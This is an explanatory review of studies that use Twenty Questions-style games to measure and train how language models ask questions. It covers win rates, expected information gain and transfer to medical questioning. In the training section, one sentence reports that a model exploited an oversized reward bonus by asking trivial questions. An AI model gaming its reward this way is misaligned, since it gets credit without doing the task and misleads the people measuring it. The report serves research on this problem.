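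### The Entity-Deduction Arena

Zhang and colleagues collected 500 things and 500 celebrities as targets. The things include animals, foods, vehicles, professions and mythical creatures. The celebrities come from 32 countries, and nearly 30% of them lived before the twentieth century. Each set has 300 targets for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing.

The questioner, called the guesser, must find the target in as few questions as possible, with a limit of 20 turns. GPT-3.5 answers the questions as the judge. It is given the target and the latest question but not the earlier conversation, because including that made its answers less accurate. About a fifth of its answers about things are "maybe", for example when the guesser asks whether chopsticks are metal. Just before the last turn, the program tells the guesser that it must now guess.

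A guesser wins if its message contains the target's exact name. This rule is consistent but can be harsh. In one game, the target was a jigsaw puzzle and GPT-4's last guess was "a puzzle". The judge answered "yes", but GPT-4 presumably still lost. The rule can also be lenient, since a question listing ten objects would win if the target were one of them.

A loss scores 0. A win scores

1 − 0.02 × max(turns − 5, 0)

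A win on turn 12 is seven turns over the free allowance of five, so it scores 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A win on the last possible turn still scores 0.70. Speed therefore matters much less than winning, as the results for the 2023 models show:

| | Things won (%) | Things score | Celebrities won (%) | Celebrities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31 | 0.26 | 50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 0.23 | 27 | 0.21 |
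| Claude 2 | 21 | 0.18 | 31 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 0.15 | 22 | 0.18 |
| Claude 1 | 16 | 0.13 | 29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 0.11 | 22 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 9 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.05 |

These models rank in the same order by score as by games won, except that the score breaks the tie between Vicuna 13B and Mistral 7B on celebrities. GPT-4's wins on things scored about 0.84 on average (0.26 divided by 0.31), which corresponds to a win on turn 13.

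### Did GPT-4 beat people?

The paper's abstract claims that strong models like GPT-4 "outperform human players by a large margin". The evidence is in the appendices. There, 108 unpaid volunteers from inside the company (Apple) played against the same judge, with 30 targets from each set:

| Games won (%) | 30 things | 30 celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 59 |
| Claude 2 | 29 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | 41 |
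| People | 24 | 31 |
| Vicuna 13B | 20 | 36 |

GPT-4 won about twice as often as the volunteers on the same targets. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 70 human games on celebrities. GPT-4's overall win rate of 31% on things isn't comparable with the volunteers' 24%, because the 30 things the volunteers played were easier for GPT-4 than the full set.

But the volunteers were not strong players. They played an average of about two games each, whereas GuessWhat?! players had to win ten games to qualify. One volunteer, looking for the jigsaw puzzle, opened with "What is the meaning of life?" Zhang and colleagues removed games with irrelevant chat or nonsensical repetition, but don't say whether they removed this one. The volunteers had some help, since they could choose to see what GPT-3.5 would have asked on the previous turn.

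GPT-4 also owes some of its advantage over the volunteers to knowing more. When the target was Reese Witherspoon, it asked GPT-3.5, which was answering the questions, whether the actress had appeared in a film directed by Martin Scorsese. Many people wouldn't think to ask that or know what to conclude from the answer. GPT-4 clearly beat these volunteers, but the study doesn't show how it would do against practised players.

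### How models lose

Zhang and colleagues describe three common mistakes, which they illustrate with games in which Vicuna 7B was looking for a printer:

- **Early enumeration.** Vicuna learned that the target was a tool or device, then went through possible uses one at a time: communication, transportation, construction, entertainment, cooking, cleaning and so on. Each "no" removed only a small part of the field.
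- **Repetition.** It asked whether the target was a thing, an object, a material object and a solid object, and later whether it was artificial and whether it was man-made.
- **Inconsistency.** It learned that the device was for work, then asked whether it was a game console.

Celebrity games have even clearer contradictions. In one, Vicuna learned that the target was male and not a comedian, and then guessed Ellen DeGeneres.

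When a questioner starts listing candidates early, it has often made a wrong assumption. In a game from Hartmann and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B had to identify a honey bee. It learned that the animal was a herbivore, lived in groups and was smaller than a car. It then asked about deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses, elephants, camels and six more kinds of mammal, and ran out of questions without asking whether the animal was a mammal. After training on the game, the same model asked that first and found the bee in 11 questions.

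Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on everyday targets such as animals, places and food. They estimated how much uncertainty about the target remained after each answer. Early questions removed most of it, but later ones often failed to separate the last few similar candidates.

### Poor questions or poor guesses?

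A model can lose because it asked poor questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. To separate these two causes, Zhang and colleagues replayed only the last turn of each game with a different model. They treat the earlier turns as a test of planning and the last turn as a test of reasoning.

| Plays up to the last turn | Plays the last turn | Things score | Celebrities score |
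|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Having GPT-4 take over from Vicuna barely improved the results. Vicuna had lost most of its games after reaching the final turn, and in those games GPT-4 took over at that turn and had to guess the target. It hardly ever guessed correctly, so Vicuna's questions had probably gathered too little information for anyone to identify the target.

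The opposite swap is harder to interpret. A won game ends at the winning guess, so Vicuna had to name the target on the same turn as GPT-4. If it asked one more sensible question instead, it presumably lost. The fall from 0.26 to 0.10 may therefore reflect different timing as well as weaker reasoning.

When GPT-4 played the last turn of human games, the score on things fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows games played by models better than games played by people. Timing could also explain the drop, because people sometimes win with lucky early guesses that a more careful replacement would not make. One player guessed "bald eagle" as soon as the judge confirmed that the target was a bird, whereas GPT-4, in its own game, asked three more questions first.

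Huang and colleagues isolated the final guess by giving several models the same finished dialogue and asking each to name the target. Stronger models succeeded more often, so working out the target from the answers is a difficulty separate from asking good questions. Models whose questions were about equally informative could also differ a lot in how often they won.

### Training on the game

Zhang and colleagues first trained Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5's games on the 600 training targets. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, having it play against the judge and using the game score as its reward. This second stage used only things as targets.

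| Games won (%) | Things | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 9 | 6 |
| Imitating all games | 13 | 16 |
| Imitating won games only | 23 | 15 |
| With reinforcement learning | 26 | 16 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 22 |
| Imitating won games only | 25 | 23 |
| With reinforcement learning | 27 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 27 |

Imitation produced most of the smaller model's gain. It also helped models find targets they had never found before, whereas reinforcement learning mainly made them more reliable on targets they already found sometimes. The smaller model's further gain from reinforcement learning may not be robust. On the 30 targets that people also played, its success rate was 28% after imitation alone and 15% after reinforcement learning was added.

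The reward included a small bonus for each "yes" in the first few turns, because an early "yes" often means the guesser is on the right track. When Zhang and colleagues made the bonus too large, the model earned it by asking trivial questions, such as whether the target was an entity.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Hartmann et al., 2026) uses a reward that is harder to collect this way. Each question earns a reward based on how much its answer raises the model's own probability for the correct target. The answerer in this version can also reply "Repeated" to tell the model that it has wasted a turn.

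Two other projects from 2026 reward questions for their expected information gain (EIG), which is how much the answer will reduce uncertainty about the target on average. Calculating this for many possible questions before every turn is slow. "Amortised" experimental design does the calculation during training, so the finished model asks good questions without it.

Hartmann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit, furniture and rivers. The reward combined EIG with a bonus for a correct guess and a penalty for every other turn. They tested the models on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories:

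| Games won (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| 7B model, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 |
| 14B model, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| 14B model, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 |

The smaller model improved much more. It had rarely made specific guesses before, and training made it guess earlier, so some of its gain may come from guessing more often rather than from asking better questions.

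Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small open Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason before each question. They rewarded the model for how well each question would divide a fixed list of 200 animals, with GPT-5 judging the likely answers. The trained model won 43.3% of games about animals, 40.7% about plants and 17.3% about celebrities. It beat the original model in these three categories and on countries. The original model had done worse when it was allowed to reason without this training.

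The plant result is better evidence of a general skill because the test animals, though never targets in training, were on the list that determined the rewards. When Kriz and colleagues replaced that list of 100 mixed animals with one of 100 mammals, success on animals fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. "Is it a mammal?" is a good opening question about animals in general, but it earned no reward when every animal on the list was a mammal.

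These October 2026 success rates are the newest here and come from a small model trained for the game. None of these studies uses Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as the questioner.

### Does the training carry over?

Skill can carry over from one kind of target to another, but not always in both directions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Vicuna 7B only on things, its average success on the 30 celebrities rose from 5% to 19%, though the result varied widely between runs. When they trained it only on celebrities, its success on the 30 things fell from 11% to 3%, perhaps because questions about age and nationality do little to help identify an object such as a printer.

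The evidence for transfer to other tasks is weaker. Both 2026 projects used MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before a multiple-choice medical question is answered. Hartmann and colleagues' smaller model improved from 46.7% to 47.6% and their larger one from 54.1% to 54.2%. The smaller model's gain is less than one extra correct answer per hundred cases, though the team describes it as good transfer.

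Kriz and colleagues report larger gains, from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Their abstract describes this as transfer from Twenty Questions, but the transfer is narrow because the model had played the game with diseases from MediQ's own list of answers, not with animals. The gains are four more correct cases out of 95 and five more out of 92, which could be due to chance.

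MediQ also leaves limited room for better questions to improve a model's score. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters could answer roughly 60% to 70% of the benchmark's cases from the opening information alone.

### Preferences as targets

The hidden target can also be a user's preferences. Tsaknakis and colleagues gave a simulated user up to three unstated preferences and had a model ask up to ten questions, which didn't have to be yes-or-no. After every question, the model wrote a full answer to the user's request. It succeeded as soon as an answer satisfied all the preferences.

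Narrowing the field helps only if the questions bear on the preference the model has to find. In one game, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini found the preference in three questions, asking about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked which Indian regional cuisine the user liked, which dishes from that region, and whether any festivals were coming up, and it asked about dietary restrictions only on its fifth question.

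Success depended heavily on the subject. With three preferences, the four models succeeded in 87% to 93% of medical conversations but only 17% to 50% of shopping ones. Medical conversations were often short, so an ordinary careful answer may have satisfied many of the preferences. The abstract gives an overall range of 32% to 98%, but the tables for the whole benchmark range from 7% to 100%.

Models can also fail to use what they learn. Tsaknakis and colleagues found that the most common errors were forgetting a preference that had already come up and following it only in part. When the researchers let the user comment on each draft in a related summarisation task, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64–80% to 98–100%. The comments both revealed preferences and corrected lapses, so the gain could come from discovering preferences better, making better use of known ones, or both.

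### Research ideas as targets

*RE-SEARCH* uses the central idea of a scientific paper as the target. The questioner gets only the research problem and may ask 100 yes-or-no questions, which another model answers after reading the paper. Every ten questions, the questioner writes its best guess at the idea. There is no exact answer to match, so instead of counting wins, three models rate from 1 to 10 how much of the idea each guess recovers.

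Gao and colleagues tested six models on 200 papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They left out newer models, whose training data might have included the papers. GPT-5.4 did best by a wide margin. All six made most of their progress in the first 30 questions, and three gained almost nothing from the other 70.

To find out why, Gao and colleagues had four models each propose a question at every turn and let one of them choose which to ask. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 5.20 after 30 questions when it chose from this shared pool, compared with 4.16 alone. It scored 4.57 when it chose among four questions of its own, and 4.43 when the question was picked from the pool at random. Gao and colleagues conclude that weaker models can recognise a good question but have trouble producing one.

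That is mostly convincing, but the models were also imperfect at choosing questions. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.6 points lower with the shared pool than alone, a loss that a better judge of questions would have avoided because the pool always included GPT-5.4's own question.

Models also had trouble thinking of the right candidate. Gao and colleagues gave them a survey of 20 to 42 possible approaches. One version included the paper's central idea, and another replaced it with a plausible decoy. Including the idea raised final scores by up to 1.25 points and helped the weakest models most. They typically asked about it within three to six questions, so they weren't just working through the list.

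Early enumeration was still common among these 2026 models. After learning that a paper used statistics of a network's weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic, without asking whether the main idea was something else. Such lists of variants made up 23% of the questions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. GPT-OSS-120B instead kept starting new lines of inquiry, and was more likely to abandon one after a "yes" than after a "no".

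## How is the value of a question measured?

A questioner can waste half its questions and still win with a lucky guess, so researchers score each question separately by its expected information gain (EIG).

### Bits on the mug table

EIG is based on entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, written H. If p(x) is the probability that candidate x is the target,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. For n equally likely candidates, this equals log₂ n. The eight mugs therefore have 3 bits of entropy, four mugs have 2 bits, and a single remaining mug has none.

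The EIG of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

EIG = H(before) − Σ p(answer) H(after that answer)

Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of eight mugs, four of them red, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. "Is it red?" leaves four mugs whatever the answer, or 2 bits, so its expected information gain (EIG) is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Asking about a single mug finds the target one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven mugs, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty, so its EIG is 3 − 7/8 × 2.81 = 0.54 bits.

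With eight mugs, a questioner who halves the remaining candidates each time needs three questions, while one who names the mugs one by one needs an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375. The seven appears twice because seven "no" answers identify the eighth mug.

EIG also depends on what the questioner believes beforehand. Suppose one red mug is the target in half of all games, and the other seven mugs are equally likely to be the target in the rest. Asking whether the target is that mug is then worth 1 bit, while asking "Is it red?" is worth 0.86 bits.

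The same quantity can be calculated from the answers instead of the candidates:

EIG = H(answer) − Σ p(x) H(answer if the target is x)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the questioner, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the target. With a reliable answerer, the second term is zero, so a yes-or-no question is worth at most 1 bit. If the answer is wrong 3% of the time, the second term is 0.19 bits and "Is it red?" yields only 0.81 bits. The best original answering model in GuessWhat?! had an error rate of 21.5%, at which the same question would yield about 0.25 bits.

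### How many questions are enough?

*Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic bounds on the average number of questions needed when the answerer is reliable. The best strategy needs at least H questions and fewer than H + 1, where H is the entropy in bits. The bounds differ by one because a questioner can't ask a fraction of a question. For example, if the questioner is 99% sure that the target is a particular mug, the entropy is only about 0.1 bits, but confirming the guess still takes a whole question.

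Huffman's algorithm finds the best strategy by working backwards. It joins the two least likely candidates into a group, treats the group as one candidate, and repeats until everything is in one group. The last join gives the first question to ask.

Always choosing the question with the highest EIG can take slightly more questions on average than necessary. Suppose five mugs have probabilities of 35%, 17%, 17%, 16% and 15%. Asking whether the target is one of the 35% and 15% mugs splits the probability exactly in half and so gains one full bit. But the other half contains three mugs, which no question can split evenly, and the search takes 2.33 questions on average. Under Huffman's algorithm, the questioner first asks whether the target is the 35% mug. That question gains only 0.93 bits, but it leaves four nearly equal mugs that two more questions can separate, so the average is 2.30.

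The loss is tiny here because the questioner can ask about any group of mugs. It can be larger when the choice of questions is limited. Suppose three mugs are in a row, the middle one is almost certain to be the target, and the questioner can ask only whether the target is to the left of some point. The search takes two questions nearly every time, although the entropy is close to zero. Dagan and colleagues explain that always asking the most even question of this kind can take up to two questions more than the entropy. They reduced this excess to one question by also letting the questioner name the most likely candidate, which it does whenever that candidate's probability is above 30%.

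### A fixed list

All these calculations need a list of candidates, a probability for each, and the answer the question would get if that candidate were the correct one. Twenty Questions supplies none of these, so researchers have to approximate them.

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, avoided the problem by giving the model a list of eight candidates in each training game, four from each of two categories such as birds and mammals. The open model Llama 2-Chat 7B wrote a question and then answered it for every candidate. The researchers calculated the question's expected information gain (EIG) from the sizes of the "yes" and "no" groups. The model kept writing questions until one split the list in half. The researchers paired that question with the earlier ones that had an EIG below 0.8 bits, and trained the model on 55,000 such pairs to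 prefer the better question.

| Test lists | Games won (%), before → after | Questions per won game | Average EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from familiar categories | 56.7 → 68.9 | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| 8 other things | 51.1 → 61.1 | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71.1 → 72.2 | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| 29 mixed concepts | 17.2 → 31.0 | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

A questioner that halved a list of eight every time would need 3.5 questions on average, counting the guess, so the trained model still used more questions than necessary. In the last row, it won more often even though its average EIG fell, but that row covers only 29 games, and the difference is between nine wins and five.

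The training helped most after a "no" answer. In one game, the untrained model was told that the target wasn't a bird and then asked whether it was a mammal, a worthless question because every remaining candidate was a mammal. The trained model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which split the four mammals in half. On lists from familiar categories, the share of worthless questions after a "no" fell from 74.1% to 61.6%.

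Mazzaccara and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be wrong in several ways. It treats all candidates as equally likely, although the model may favour some. It forces a "yes" or "no" answer to questions such as whether a dinosaur is living. It also assumes the model remembers which candidates it has ruled out. The score is therefore the question's value to an ideal player with the same list. A model that had forgotten the first answer would learn something from "Is it a mammal?", but the question would still score zero.

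### Candidates that the model suggests

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had the model write its own list and update it as the game went on. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model suggests a varied batch of candidates that might fit the answers so far.
2. It checks each one against every earlier question and answer. The program drops those that conflict and gives the rest equal weight.
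3. The model proposes several questions.
4. For each question, the program reads off how probable the model considers each answer for each candidate, and calculates the EIG.
5. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.

An example from the paper shows why step 4 uses the second formula for EIG. The target is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of entropy beforehand and 0.17 bits once the person is known, so the question's EIG is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has almost as much entropy beforehand, 0.89 bits. But 0.88 bits would remain even if the man were identified as Barack Obama or Elvis Presley, so that question's EIG is only 0.01 bits.

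They tested six models on 100 targets from each of three sets. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Games won by GPT-4o (%) | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Asked to reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Chooses among the proposed questions itself | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Picks the question with the least predictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
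| BED-LLM without the check in step 2 | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Across all models and sets, BED-LLM won 37.4 percentage points more games than asking the model for a question. Calculating the expected information gain (EIG) also worked much better than having GPT-4o judge which question was most informative.

Ignoring the second term of the formula lowered GPT-4o's score by 5 points on animals and 22 on celebrities, perhaps because its predictions about people's lives are more often uncertain. Leaving out the check in step 2 lowered scores even more, since models often generate candidates that earlier answers have ruled out.

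The estimate depends on the quality of the suggested candidates. If the target isn't among them, a question can split the list perfectly and still do little to find it. Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to suggest the same few candidates, so they prompt for variety. The check can also remove the target. In the yoga mat game, a model that treated such mats as certainly not plastic would drop the target after the answer that it was plastic, and would drop it again whenever it was suggested. Models can differ on facts like this, but BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers.

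### Beliefs without candidates

Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *GuessingGame*, let models ask questions of any form, such as "What material is it made of?" They didn't list candidate objects at all. After each answer, another model scores how strongly it supports or contradicts various concepts. "Shiny and metallic" might give 0.9 for metal, 0.7 for steel and 0.6 for aluminium. The program multiplies the belief in each concept by e raised to its score, then rescales all the beliefs to add up to 1. The gain is the distance between the old beliefs b and the new beliefs b′:

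gain = Σ b′(c) log [ b′(c) / b(c) ]

where the sum runs over the concepts c. This is the gain from the answer the model actually got, not the average over possible answers. It also measures how far the beliefs moved, not whether they became more certain or more accurate.

In games played by the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a gain one standard deviation higher on the belief measure was associated with games that were 43% shorter. For a second measure, which removes objects from a database of common knowledge as answers rule them out, the figure was 19%. Hutson and colleagues also applied the belief measure to games between people and a model answerer, where it tracked game length even more closely than in the models' own games. They suggest that it may capture how informative questions are in general, but call the evidence preliminary.

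Another possible explanation is the formula itself, which treats a concept that has not come up before as having a belief of one in a trillion. If a new concept takes 10% of the belief, it adds about 3.7 bits to the gain, while an old concept that doubles from 10% to 20% adds 0.2 bits. The measure therefore depends mostly on how much belief goes to new concepts, and early answers are likely to introduce more new concepts than later ones. Short games could then have a higher average gain partly because they are short.

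The study also restricted how the model could ask questions. Llama won 39.4% of games with no restrictions, 80.0% when it couldn't ask two questions of the same type in a row, and 97.4% when it had to ask open questions until it was ready to guess. The last increase is little evidence that Llama chose better questions, since an open answer can give far more than one bit. The result of banning repeated types is more informative, because the ban stopped runs of questions such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany.

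### Do reasoning models ask better questions?

In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) hid one of the world's 40 most populous cities and gave the model 30 turns to find it. Forty equally likely cities have 5.32 bits of entropy. After each answer, another model removed the cities that no longer fitted, and the gain was the resulting drop in entropy. Each model played 120 games with the list of remaining cities in view and 120 without it. These are the results without the list:

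| | Games won (%) | Turns | Bits per turn | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 94 | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 93 | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |

Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models ask more informative questions. But Qwen3-8B without reasoning gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the target, and still failed to name it in 92% of its games. The remaining 0.37 bits is less than the uncertainty between two equally likely cities.

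The instructions may explain the low gain per turn. They told the questioner to avoid questions that "reveal the specific target", although it could win only by naming the city. A model that took this literally would keep asking until turn 30, and the useless late questions would lower its gain per turn. But Qwen3-30B without reasoning still had 1.5 bits of uncertainty left, so its questions probably were worse.

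The games with the list in view are a fairer comparison for the larger model. Qwen3-30B won all of them, taking 7.1 turns with reasoning and 8.0 without. Reasoning made a bigger difference to Qwen3-8B, which won every game in 8.9 turns with reasoning and 77% of games in 16.0 turns without.

Pedrozo and colleagues also checked how often the models chose, from the questions they considered while reasoning, the one that would have removed the most cities given the actual target. The models did so only 19% to 36% of the time, but they couldn't know the target. By that standard, naming the right mug on the first turn scores 3 bits, although its EIG is 0.54. A model that always chose the question with the highest EIG would often miss the one that turned out best.

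### What models ask, and when

Huang and colleagues estimated expected information gain (EIG) for Twenty Questions using a fixed list of candidates that the questioner never sees. One version of the list has 405 animals, places, foods and objects. After each answer, the program multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the candidate fits the answer, by 0.02 if it conflicts, and by 0.50 if the question has no clear answer for it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. One mistaken answer therefore makes the target much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

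Because less uncertainty remains later in the game, they divide each question's EIG by the remaining entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. The drawback is that even a perfect questioner's normalised score changes from turn to turn. On the mug table, three halving questions score 1/3, 1/2 and 1. With 405 equally likely candidates, a halving question scores only about 0.12 on the first turn. The score is therefore easiest to interpret when used to compare questions asked at the same point in a game.

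To check the normalised score, Huang and colleagues showed a person 200 pairs of questions, each pair written for the same point in a game, and asked which question would narrow the candidates more. The person agreed with the score on 153 pairs (76.5%), and on 86.5% of the pairs where they were most confident.

Another measure, "pass mass", is the share of the current belief on candidates for which the question has no clear "yes" or "no" answer. For example, "Is it a living thing?" has no clear answer for a Christmas tree. Pass mass rose during the game for most models, probably because the last few candidates are so similar that only borderline questions separate them. A high pass mass didn't always mean a lower success rate, and several of the stronger models used unclear answers well.

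The same study used problems in which the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing, so they didn't need to estimate beliefs. In logic puzzles, models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to choose the missing facts, no model got exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles missing two facts, or in more than 20% of those missing three.

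A poor first question did little harm if the next one was relevant. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually collecting all the necessary facts was then within 5 percentage points of the chance after a good first question. Order mattered more in medical problems, where one finding determines what to check next. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that collected every necessary fact in the wrong order were less accurate than those that followed the correct order.

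### Planning for the worst case

EIG is an average, so a strategy that scores well on it can still produce a few very long games. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) instead assume an opponent who knows the questioner's strategy and picks the item that takes longest to find.

Against such an opponent, the questioner benefits from being unpredictable. Suppose three mugs are left and each question can name only one. If the questioner always names the same mug first, the opponent never chooses that mug, and the search always takes two questions. If the questioner picks the first mug at random, the first guess is right a third of the time, and the average falls to 1.67 questions whichever mug the opponent chose.

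In Game of Thought, a language model proposes three questions at each point and the program looks three questions ahead. It then works out how often to choose each question so that no item is too costly, and draws one at random with those probabilities. Cui and colleagues compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a 2024 method that looks equally far ahead but maximises information gain. The table gives the number of questions for the hardest item, with GPT-4.1 writing the questions:

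| | 136 common items | 25 cat and dog breeds | 100 diseases | 59 car faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 13.8 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 11 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Game of Thought | 10.2 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 7.9 |

Maximising gain did worse than GPT-4.1 alone in the breeds game, and looking further ahead didn't solve this. When both methods searched every possible continuation of the game, the hardest breed took 8 questions with Uncertainty of Thoughts and 5.64 with Game of Thought.

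Game of Thought makes random choices, so its figures are averages over ten games per item, and a single game could take longer than the table suggests. The results also assume that the answerer never contradicts the program's sorting of the items. Cui and colleagues made this assumption because contradictions often forced the search to restart when they tried to reproduce the earlier method with a separate model as answerer.

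EIG also leaves out how much each target matters. In another version of the test, the penalty for a game is the number of questions multiplied by the severity of the disease, rated from 1 to 10. The highest penalty for any disease was 110.0 with Uncertainty of Thoughts and 78.3 with Game of Thought, which can ask about the dangerous diseases early.

### Questions that nobody would ask

A question can have a high expected information gain (EIG) and still be strange. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to split the items as evenly as possible, it sometimes asked whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M or had more than seven characters.

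These questions work well because a list of names can always be put in alphabetical order. Dagan and colleagues proved that such comparisons, together with questions naming single items, are enough to keep the average number of questions within one of the entropy. A model could therefore play almost perfectly using only the list and the spelling of the names, with no other information about the items. Matching Huffman's strategy exactly can require questions about arbitrary groups, such as "Is it the fox, the elk or the robin?" The number of different questions that must be available to match it for every set of probabilities grows roughly as 1.25ⁿ for n items.

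The measures deal with only part of this problem. The second term of the EIG formula and pass mass can be used to detect a question that the answerer can't answer clearly, such as the one about thrash metal. Neither penalizes the question about A to M, because it has a clear answer.

Cui and colleagues therefore told the models not to ask such questions. On the common items, this raised GPT-4.1's worst case from 11.7 to 13.8 questions when it played alone and from 9.4 to 10.2 with Game of Thought. People may face the same limit in crowded GuessWhat?! pictures.

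A more general remedy would be to subtract the effort, delay and risk of getting an answer from the question's value, but none of these measures does so. Huang and colleagues point out that the measures treat all questions as equal in these respects, although real questions differ. In their medical problems, asking how long the pain has lasted counts the same as looking inside the abdomen with a camera.

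## What do multi-turn deduction tests measure that single-shot visual question answering does not?

In a multi-turn deduction game, a questioner has to ask good questions, remember the answers, apply them to what it sees, and decide when it knows enough to guess, none of which VQA tests.

### How the two tests differ

| | Single-shot VQA | Multi-turn deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | the test's author | the model |
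| Where the information comes from | the model gets it all at the start | the model has to ask for it |
| What the model must remember | nothing from other items | every answer so far, and what each one rules out |
| When to stop | after one answer | when the model decides to guess, or runs out of questions |
| How errors build up | a mistake costs one item | a mistake can rule out the target and spoil every later question |
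| Chance level | 50% for a yes-or-no question | 1 in 18 with 18 candidates |
| Cost | one reply per item | a reply for every turn, plus the answerer's replies |

In the mug table example, a questioner that mistakes the small target for a large mug can lose the whole game, while a model that miscounts the red mugs gets one VQA item wrong.

Models are often bad at recovering from such mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 language models the same tasks, either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. The models tended to assume the missing details, write a full solution too early, and then rely on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation partly restored performance,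 so some of the drop came from mistakes in those replies.

A low chance level makes a win more convincing, but only if the question limit stops the model from trying every candidate. One computer version of the board game Guess Who? allowed 40 questions for 24 characters, so a model could name them all. Grand and colleagues changed this to eight questions for 100 characters, with a single guess, in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025). Seven questions that each halve the candidates can separate up to 128 characters, so a good player has one question to spare.

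### A conversation can still test only answering

A test can have several turns without being a deduction game. For *MULTIVERSE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write conversations about pictures between a user and an assistant, and kept 647 of them, with about four turns each. The model under test takes the assistant's part, but the user's questions are fixed in advance, so the model's replies don't affect what it is asked next. In the standard version, the model sees GPT-4o's earlier replies instead of its own. Each turn is therefore a VQA item with the earlier conversation supplied as context.

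Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong models struggle with multi-turn interaction, because none of the 18 they tested averaged more than 50%. But the test was already hard for GPT-4o, the highest scorer, on the first turn, when there was no earlier conversation to follow. It scored 48.6% on that turn and 49.1% on the fourth.

Most of the other models improved during the conversation, although the questions were meant to get harder. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 9.1% to 31.8%, probably because GPT-4o's replies showed it what kind of answer would score well. Scores were generally much lower when the models had to continue from their own replies.

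The abstract describes the best score as a 50% success rate, which is also misleading. The score multiplies the share of a checklist that a reply satisfies by a rating out of 10. A reply that satisfied 70% of the checklist and got a 7 would score 49%. GPT-4o graded the replies using its own as the reference, so its first place is weak evidence that it performs best.

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses an examiner model that chooses its questions as the conversation goes on. It can follow up about the same object or ask about a plausible object that isn't in the picture. This can expose inconsistent answers, which a single question can't, but the model being tested never asks questions itself.

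### The same targets with less and less information

Wang and Rambow, whose four conditions use the same pictures and targets, came closer to a direct comparison.

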